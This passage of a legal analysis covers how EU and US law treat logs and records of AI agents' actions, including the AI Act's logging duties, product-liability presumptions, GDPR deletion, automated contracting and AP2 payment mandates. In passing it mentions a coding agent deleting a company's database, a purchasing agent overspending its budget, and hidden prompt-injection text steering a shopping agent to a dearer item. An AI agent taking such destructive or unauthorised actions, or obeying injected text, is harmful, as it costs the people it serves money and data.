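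The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists them as the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance guide, wrongly applies much the same list to every high-risk system.

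Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs that are under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. A firm that deletes logs after six months may therefore still have to explain why so short a period suited the system.

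Under the EU AI Act, the duty to keep logs depends on who controls them, which matters when a vendor hosts the agent. A deployer has to keep logs that the software writes to the deployer's own servers, but if the deployer cannot export the logs, the duty probably falls on the vendor alone. Public authorities can demand a provider's logs, but the Act gives clients no such right. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, none of which goes to the client.

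*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that technical logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI share the work. It argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which these logs miss. The practical point is sound, as the partner's click at 14:31 illustrates, but the legal point is more doubtful because Article 12 requires the names of the people who checked a result only for biometric systems. This suggests that legislators chose not to require them elsewhere.

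### Which agents count as high-risk

Under the Act, a system is usually high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III, or because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that falls under the safety laws in Annex I and needs an outside assessment. Being an agent does not by itself make a system high-risk. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the Annex III fields. In *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the law firm Cuatrecasas adds biometrics, migration and access to essential services.

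| Agent's task | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Screening job applicants | Yes |
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Yes, except to detect fraud |
| Pricing a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Researching facts and law for a judge | Yes |
| Researching law for a lawyer's brief | No |
| Testing a company's supplier invoices | No |
| Buying laboratory tests for a client | No |
| Drafting a doctor's visit note | Only if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment |

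The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database and the research tools in *Lacey* would normally fall outside the high-risk rules too. Even within an Annex III field, a provider can claim an exemption for a system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its assessment before selling the system, and the exemption never covers a system that profiles people.

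A professional firm can also become a provider without intending to. If the consultancy used a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, it would have changed the agent's intended purpose to a high-risk one, and Article 25 would make it the provider of the resulting system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original vendor to help the new provider with documentation and technical access. But the vendor does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A consultancy that ignored such a term would have to meet the provider's logging duties without any right under the Act to the vendor's help.

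### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The logging rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026, and many web pages still give it. The European Union changed the timetable partly because of delays to technical standards and to the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

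Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. A recital extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. An agent vendor may not stay exempt for long, because it may replace the underlying model several times a year, and at least some of those replacements would seem to change the design significantly.

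### A logging standard still in draft

A provider can comply with Article 12 without following any particular standard. But a provider that follows a standard cited in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, benefits from a presumption of conformity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. No logging standard has been cited there. The Commission announced the first citation of an AI Act standard on 19 October 2026, and that standard covers quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

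CEN, one of Europe's standards bodies, opened the European draft standard on logging, *prEN 18229-1*, for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027. The draft relies on an international one, ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached the final-draft stage by June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* page gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the international standard.

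To save time, CEN and its electrical engineering counterpart, CENELEC (2025), decided that AI standards could skip the final vote if the comment stage went well. Any comments would then wait for the next version. Even if the European draft comes out on time, only six months will remain before the Annex III rules apply, and the Commission must still review the standard before citing it. Providers will have to design their logs before they know which standard gives them the presumption of conformity.

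The draft defines traceability as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or the provider to verify that the system worked as intended. This is a narrower requirement than an audit trail that lets an outsider work out who authorised a purchase. The draft's definition of harm covers injury to health and interference with fundamental rights, so the consultancy's $8,000 overspend would not normally count as harm.

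Its definition of an event is more useful because it includes an expected change that does not occur. A provider that expected a person to approve each order could therefore log a missing approval as an event. According to VDE, the international draft lists human oversight as one of three triggers for logging, alongside routine operation and automated monitoring.

### What the Product Liability Directive covers

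The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It treats software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A developer cannot use contract terms to limit what it owes an injured person under the directive.

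The new Product Liability Directive covers products that first reach the EU market, or first go into use there, after 8 December 2026. Originally, it covered only products from after 9 December, and the old directive covers only those from before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product first sold on that day. A correction of 7 May 2026 closed this gap.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. A claimant should therefore start with the national statute. National laws may differ on one defence, because states can choose to hold manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered with the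 scientific knowledge of the time.

Only natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies, can suffer damage that the directive compensates. Someone who takes over an injured person's claim, such as an insurer that has paid it, can also sue. The damage must be one of the following:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless its owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes
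- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes

The directive covers financial losses only if they result from one of these harms. An injured person can claim lost wages, for example, but someone who only paid too much cannot claim. The consultancy's client therefore has no claim under the directive. PocketOS would have none either, because it is a company and used its database for business. A patient harmed by the wrong drug would have a claim if defective software caused the doctor to prescribe it.

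### Disclosure and presumptions

Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive lets a claimant ask the court to order disclosure. The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The defendant must then disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", limited to what is necessary and proportionate. Courts can protect trade secrets and order a party to present its evidence in an easily understandable form. A vendor might therefore have to explain a trace of several hundred steps instead of just handing over the file. A defendant can obtain evidence from the claimant in a similar way.

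The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 makes this easier with presumptions.

| What happens in the case | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use | The product was defective |
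| The claimant proves a defect that typically causes such damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

A defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The first is easier to trigger than the most severe American sanctions for lost evidence, because the claimant does not have to show that the defendant intended to deprive another party of evidence.

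The second connects the directive to the AI Act. According to one of the directive's recitals, it covers products that lack the legally required means to log their operation. From December 2027, a vendor that sells a high-risk agent without the logging Article 12 requires may therefore face a presumption that the agent was defective. The recital does not mention cases where a product logged its operation properly but somebody later deleted the logs.

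### A log deleted in 2028 and a claim in 2030

Suppose a vendor sells an agent that ranks emergency calls for an ambulance service, which is a high-risk use under Annex III. Assume also that six months is an appropriate period for keeping its logs and that no health-records law requires a longer one.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2028 | The vendor places the agent on the EU market |
| 1 March 2028 | The agent ranks a stroke patient's call as non-urgent, and the delay leaves him disabled |
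| 2 September 2028 | The vendor and the ambulance service delete the log |
| 15 May 2030 | The patient learns from a published review that the agent misranked stroke calls, and who made it |
| 15 May 2033 | His three years to start a claim end |
| 10 January 2038 | The ten-year limit would end any claim not yet started |

The three-year limit starts on the day the patient knew, or reasonably should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The ten-year limit starts on the day the product went on the market, regardless of when he found out. It rises to 25 years if a personal injury takes so long to appear that the person cannot sue within ten.

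By the time the patient learns of the defect, the log has been gone for 20 months. If he sues on the last possible day, that gap will have grown to more than four and a half years. The vendor can argue that it has not failed to disclose anything, because the log is no longer at its disposal. That seems the better reading of Article 9, though a court might be less sympathetic if the vendor knew of complaints when it deleted the log.

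The patient could still rely on the last presumption in the table, because the review makes a defect likely and the missing log makes it harder to prove. Deleting the log early could hurt the vendor as much as the patient, since the vendor would then have to rebut the presumption without the record that might have shown that the agent ranked this call correctly and a dispatcher overruled it.

Other records may survive, because the AI Act requires providers to keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, the same period as the directive's main limit on claims. That documentation could show how the vendor designed and tested the agent, but not what the agent did with one call in March 2028.

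The ambulance service might also hold the only copy of a log. Article 9 allows a court to order the defendant, normally the vendor, to disclose evidence, but it does not itself cover a customer that is not a party to the case. The patient would need a national procedure for obtaining evidence from third parties, much as Robert Peck needed a subpoena for his doctor's software supplier.

CEN's *prEN 18229-1* could reduce the mismatch. If a hazardous situation can cause irreversible harm, it requires logs to be kept until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. Under that rule, six months would be too short for calls about strokes. But the rule is still a draft, and it would not cover agents outside the high-risk categories.

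### Claims that stay under national law

Most clients who lose money through an agent's mistake in consulting, legal or accounting work will have to rely on national contract and negligence law, which the directive leaves in place. The ordinary time limit for a contract claim is five years in France and three years in Germany, where it runs from the end of the year in which the claim arose and the claimant learned of it or should have. A log kept for only six months could easily be deleted before either limit expires.

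Rules on obtaining evidence also vary by country. German courts can order a party to produce particular documents, but Germany has no equivalent of American discovery. A company that lost €1 million through an agent's error could therefore find it harder to obtain the trace there than a consumer injured by defective software would. A contractual right to the records, like the one proposed for the consultancy's client, is more useful in such a country than in the United States.

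The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system and presume that a defendant who refused had breached its duty of care. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The proposal would have done little for the consultancy's client, because it excluded contract claims and the purchasing agent is not high-risk.

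### When data protection law requires deletion

Keeping every trace for ten years would solve the timing problem, but it could violate the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A trace usually contains personal data, such as the partner's name and the emails of the laboratory's staff. Under the principle of storage limitation, a firm may keep data that identify people only as long as its purposes require. The EU confirmed in its 2026 amendment that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the AI Act.

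People can also ask a firm to erase their data. Article 17 of the GDPR allows the firm to refuse if it has a legal obligation to keep the data, or needs the data to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. Suppose a rejected job applicant asks a recruiter to erase the log of the AI agent that ranked her. If she asks two months after the rejection, the recruiter can cite the AI Act's requirement to keep logs for at least six months. After eight months, it would need another reason, such as a discrimination claim that she could still bring.

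The exception for legal claims does not allow a firm to keep everything in case somebody sues. The firm should be able to connect each type of record to a realistic claim and a date after which nobody can bring it. The consultancy can easily do this for the trace of a $48,000 purchase, which it could keep until the time limit for contract claims has passed, but would find it much harder for every prompt its staff typed that year.

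The ambulance service has a harder choice, because keeping full recordings of all emergency calls until 2038 would mean storing thousands of people's health data to prepare for a handful of claims. It could instead keep each call's time, ranking and software version for ten years and delete the recordings sooner. It could then prove how the agent ranked a call, but might not be able to prove what the patient had said.

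The GDPR can also help someone who wants a record preserved. Under Article 18, people can require a firm to keep their personal data when the firm no longer needs it but they need it for a legal claim. This works like a legal hold imposed by the claimant, but the claimant must make the request before the firm deletes the data. The stroke patient would have had to ask by the start of September 2028, well before he knew about the defect.

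People can also request a copy of their own data without starting a lawsuit. In *Pankki S* (2023), a case about access logs, the EU's Court of Justice held that a Finnish bank's customer, who was also its employee, was entitled to know when and why the bank's staff had looked at his data, but not normally which employees had done so. A person could use the same right to ask when a firm's agent had opened their file. The consultancy's client is a company, so it has no such right over its own information.

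## When agents buy and sign: payment mandates and electronic contract law

The EU's logging duties do not cover an agent that buys laboratory tests. Whether the consultancy owes the laboratory $48,000 depends on ordinary contract law, which dealt with automated orders long before AI agents existed. Newer payment systems are meant to prevent such disputes by having the user sign a mandate, a statement of what the agent may buy.

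### Contracts that nobody reviewed

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute that American state-law commissioners issued in 1999. DLA Piper's *eSignature and ePayment News and Trends* (2025) explains that businesses then doubted whether electronic records and signatures were valid. Every state except New York has adopted a version, some with changes. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds to messages without a person reviewing each step. The official commentary suggests that courts could read this definition to include software that learns from experience.

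Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what the agents were doing or what terms they agreed to. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. If a laboratory employee read the acceptance email at 14:16 and booked the tests, the consultancy could not escape the contract just because none of its own staff had read the quote.

The laboratory would still have to prove that the acceptance was the consultancy's act. Section 9 lets it do so "in any manner", including by showing that a security procedure works. The laboratory could use the email's technical details, the agent's trace, or earlier orders from the same mailbox that the consultancy had paid without complaint. The statute does not require a log or a particular kind of signature, so the outcome may depend on which records each side kept.

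Section 10 mostly protects against errors made by people rather than by their software. Someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a supplier's automated site can cancel the order if the site gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The buyer must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The consultancy could not use this rule because its own agent made the mistake, so it would have to rely on the general law of mistake.

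### *Quoine v B2C2*: trades at 250 times the market rate

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and placed most of the standing offers that kept trading going. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new offers to trade ether for bitcoin, and by 19 April few were left. Quoine's software then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

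That price came from a trading firm, B2C2. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed its software to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of a term that made completed orders "irreversible".

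B2C2 won its contract claim against Quoine at trial in the Singapore International Commercial Court (*B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*, 2019). The judge said that traders must have procedures to guard against the risks of algorithmic trading. Quoine appealed, arguing that its customers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 had known this.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal rejected this defence. In its view, the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. At common law, such an assumption does not undo a contract, even if the other side knows about it. The consultancy's agent made a similar mistake, because it had the right price but the wrong budget. On this reasoning, the contract with the laboratory would probably stand.

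The majority also considered what B2C2 had known. Its software was deterministic (it always gave the same output for the same input), and neither side knew about the trades until afterwards. The judges therefore examined the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote the software until the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake.

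### Proving what the programmer knew

Boonen first set the fallback at "a very high number", then cut it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. The trial judge accepted that he had legitimate reasons, mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen also changed the code on 13 April, the day of Quoine's password error, but the judge accepted that he did not know about the error. A dated code history with a reason for each change could support or undermine either explanation.

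A court would also need any alerts and messages from the following six days, because a firm that notices a fault and lets its software keep trading may be exploiting the fault. The majority found no evidence that B2C2 had noticed it. Quoine had missed the fault in its own system partly because someone had switched off the notification that should have reported it.

At 6:15 on the morning after the trades, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the email came too late to prove what Boonen had known beforehand and, if anything, suggested that he had not planned for such an event. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, thought any human would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. He also thought a court should be able to consider a party's attempt to keep the benefit of a mistake after discovering it. His approach would make the email central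 evidence. A firm whose agent makes a surprising deal should therefore keep records of its staff's first reactions as well as the software's design history.

### A model that nobody programmed step by step

Boonen chose the number 10, but nobody wrote a rule telling the consultancy's agent to accept $48,000. The people who shaped the purchase, from the model's developers to the partner, may never have thought about the laboratory's quote. The model might also have rejected the same quote on another run, so a court cannot infer from its output what a programmer intended. The Singapore judges confined their test to deterministic algorithms.

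Part of their approach could still work, because they also considered what the people running the software knew. Suppose the laboratory had its own sales agent, which quoted $480,000 for tests worth $48,000, and the consultancy's agent accepted. A court could examine the laboratory's instructions to its agent, any alerts about the unusual price, and whether staff opened them. An instruction never to correct a buyer's mistake would be damaging evidence against the laboratory.

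The case would be harder to decide if the sales agent's trace included the sentence "the buyer has probably misread the price" and no employee had read it. A court would have to decide whether model-generated text can count as the laboratory's knowledge. *Quoine* does not resolve this question, because B2C2's software only calculated prices.

### The UN's model law

In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting that countries can enact. It expressly covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner". The UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on the text, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), without a vote on 4 December.

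Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed the software's actions. Under Article 7, any procedure the parties have agreed on determines to whom an action is attributed. If they have not agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A party cannot avoid attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. The consultancy would therefore be responsible to the laboratory for the acceptance email, though the article does not settle whether the client must reimburse the consultancy.

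Under Article 8, which is optional, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. With this rule, the court in *Quoine* would have focused less on why Boonen chose the number and more on whether the two customers could have expected to pay 250 times the going rate, and B2C2 might well have lost.

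The consultancy would probably lose under the same rule. It had given its agent a mailbox without a spending cap, and the laboratory had no reason to suspect a $40,000 limit. An earlier email telling the laboratory about the limit could change the outcome.

The model law has no force until a country enacts it. According to the UN Information Service (2024), more than 100 jurisdictions have enacted UNCITRAL's other texts on electronic commerce, but evidence that any has enacted this one is hard to find.

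### What the user and the merchant sign

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard and American Express, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. At launch, AP2 had separate mandates for the user's intent, the basket and the payment. Version 0.2, which Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* dates to April 2026, has only two. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and by what means.

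Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, so it serves the same purpose as the old intent mandate. A closed mandate authorises one particular purchase. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards and will continue developing the protocol.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant signs the basket, and the software puts the signed basket's hash in both closed mandates. The hash prevents anyone from using the payment mandate for a different basket.

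| Record | Who signs | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Basket | Merchant | The items and price the merchant offered |
| Open mandates | The user, or the agent's provider on the user's behalf | The limits on items, sellers and spending |
| Closed mandates, user present | The user, or the agent's provider on the user's behalf | Approval of one basket and payment |
| Closed mandates, user absent | The agent | The purchase the agent chose |
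| Receipts | Merchant and payment processor | Whether each accepted or rejected the mandate it received |

### A purchase with the user present

If the laboratory and the consultancy had used AP2, and the partner had been at a computer when the quote arrived, the laboratory would have signed a basket listing the tests at $48,000. The agent would have prepared the two mandates and sent them to a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software with no language model. The partner would have seen the price there and confirmed it, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software would have signed both mandates.

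The agent would then send the payment mandate to the credential provider, the company that holds the partner's payment details. The provider would check the mandate and, if it passed, return a payment token, a code that authorises this payment. The agent would give the token and the checkout mandate to the laboratory, which would compare the checkout mandate with its basket before taking payment. In a later dispute, an expert could recompute the hashes to check whether the basket, mandates and receipts belonged together.

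This would solve the main problem with the click at 14:31, because the partner would no longer be approving the agent's summary. A partner who confirmed a screen showing $48,000 would struggle to deny having authorised that price.

### A purchase with the user absent

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample data for an agent's purchase of gold trainers in a women's size 9. The open mandates allow one pair from one named shop for at most $200. They take effect at 02:12:37 UTC on 28 April 2026 and expire an hour later. The agent finds the trainers for $199, signs the payment mandate after 13 seconds and signs the checkout mandate six seconds after that. The shop checks that the item and seller match the open checkout mandate. The credential provider checks the payee and the price, so a payment of $201 would fail.

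If the consultancy's partner had signed an open payment mandate with a $40,000 maximum, the credential provider would have had to refuse a $48,000 payment. But the agent accepted the quote by email, and refusing a payment does not cancel an existing contract. The mandate would have prevented the overspend only if the laboratory took orders solely through the protocol.

Version 0.2 does not specify how one shopping agent can pass its mandate to another, so after the handoff between the consultancy's two agents, the second might have had no mandate.

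### What a valid mandate does not prove

The protocol's documentation goes too far in saying that mandates that pass all the checks can serve as evidence of what the user "saw". One reason is that the user may not have signed anything. In one version of the protocol, the user signs with a digital credential from an independent issuer. In another, the agent's provider obtains consent on its own screen and signs with its own key, as in the trainers example. If the user denies seeing that screen, the signature proves only that the provider's system signed. The provider's login and approval records would then matter, but they come from the party the user may be blaming for the purchase.

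A mandate also stores the terms of the purchase rather than an image of the screen. When the user has an independent credential, the signing request can include the text of the confirmation screen, such as the merchant's name and a table of items and prices. A copy of that request would be better evidence of what the user saw than the mandate alone, but it would not prove that the user read or understood the text.

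Vague instructions cause a different problem. In one of the documentation's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The protocol has a standard field for the spending limit but none for "close to the main stage", so the agent has to turn that phrase into particular tickets or some other condition that software can check. Suppose the agent decides that row 30 is close enough, and the user approves a mandate listing those seats. The mandate shows that the user approved row 30, but a court would need the user's original words to judge whether the agent interpreted the request sensibly.

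The protocol does offer some protection against misunderstandings. Before a user leaves an agent to shop alone, the agent must tell the user how it has interpreted the request. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the request can also require the user to come back and confirm. A record of either exchange would be useful in a dispute.

Every signature can also be valid even when a web page has misled the agent. The documentation assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, so the mandate serves mainly to limit the damage. If the user allows the agent to spend up to $200 on trainers at any of three shops, hidden text could steer it to a $199 pair when another approved shop sells the same trainers for $120. The purchase would pass every check, but the user would have overpaid by $79. Only a trace containing the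 page as the agent received it could show why the agent chose the more expensive pair.

The records may not survive until a dispute, because the protocol does not specify how long anyone must keep them. The payment mandate contains only the basket's hash, so nobody can work out from it what the user bought if the merchant and the agent have both lost the checkout mandate. A business that buys through an agent should save its own copies of both mandates, the signed basket and the receipts.

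An agent with a user's permission may also need the shop's permission to use its website. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into users' Amazon accounts, even though the users had asked it to, because Amazon had not authorised the access. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reported in June that the case was before the Ninth Circuit. In such a case, a mandate would prove what the user wanted, but not that the shop had authorised the access.

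### The card networks' schemes

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, is narrower than AP2. It mainly lets a merchant verify that a web request comes from a genuine agent, according to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*. A signed request would let the merchant identify the agent, which Railway could not do from PocketOS's token. But it would not by itself show what the user had approved, so Visa's protocol could complement AP2 rather than replace it.

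Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them tokens that stand in for the customer's card number. The network can then recognise that an agent made the payment, but the token alone does not prove that the agent chose the right product. OpenAI and Stripe have a protocol that connects a chatbot directly to a merchant's checkout.

An agent purchase may not produce a mandate. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common format for shopping agents and merchants, offers AP2 mandates as an extension. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains that the extension is active only if both the business and the shopping platform support it. Even when a mandate exists, it only provides evidence, and the card network's dispute rules and ordinary law still determine who pays for a mistake.

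### Docusign's proposal for public filings

Docusign, the electronic-signature company, proposed a broader record in a 2026 paper for secretaries of state, the officials who keep most American states' business registers. The audit trail would include an agent's inputs, its outputs and the points at which a person made a decision, but not the model's internal workings. The paper appears on the website of the secretaries' national association, NASS.

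In the paper's example, a business owner discovers that an AI agent has replaced her company's officers in the state register without her approval. With the proposed log, staff could look up what information the agent relied on, what it filed and who approved the change. Docusign wants states to require a tamper-evident log for high-risk filings and those that carry a fee. The log would be a separate file with its own retention period, written in plain language that a judge could read. The person making the filing would remain fully liable for its content.

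Such a record could fill some of the gaps that a payment mandate leaves. The inputs could include the user's original request and the web page that misled the agent. The record of human decisions could show whether anyone corrected the agent's interpretation before it acted. The record would still need to include the approval screen.

Docusign has a commercial interest in the proposal. It sells AI agents for contract work and calls its own product a "system of record". Its paper recommends that someone outside the AI system hold the log under independent validation, a service Docusign would be well placed to sell. The recommendation is still sound, since Horizon showed the danger of leaving the only full record with one side and its supplier. But a state could keep the logs in its own archive or let several companies compete to hold them. Officials who adopt the proposal should specify an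 open format and a right to export the records, so that they can change suppliers without losing old evidence.
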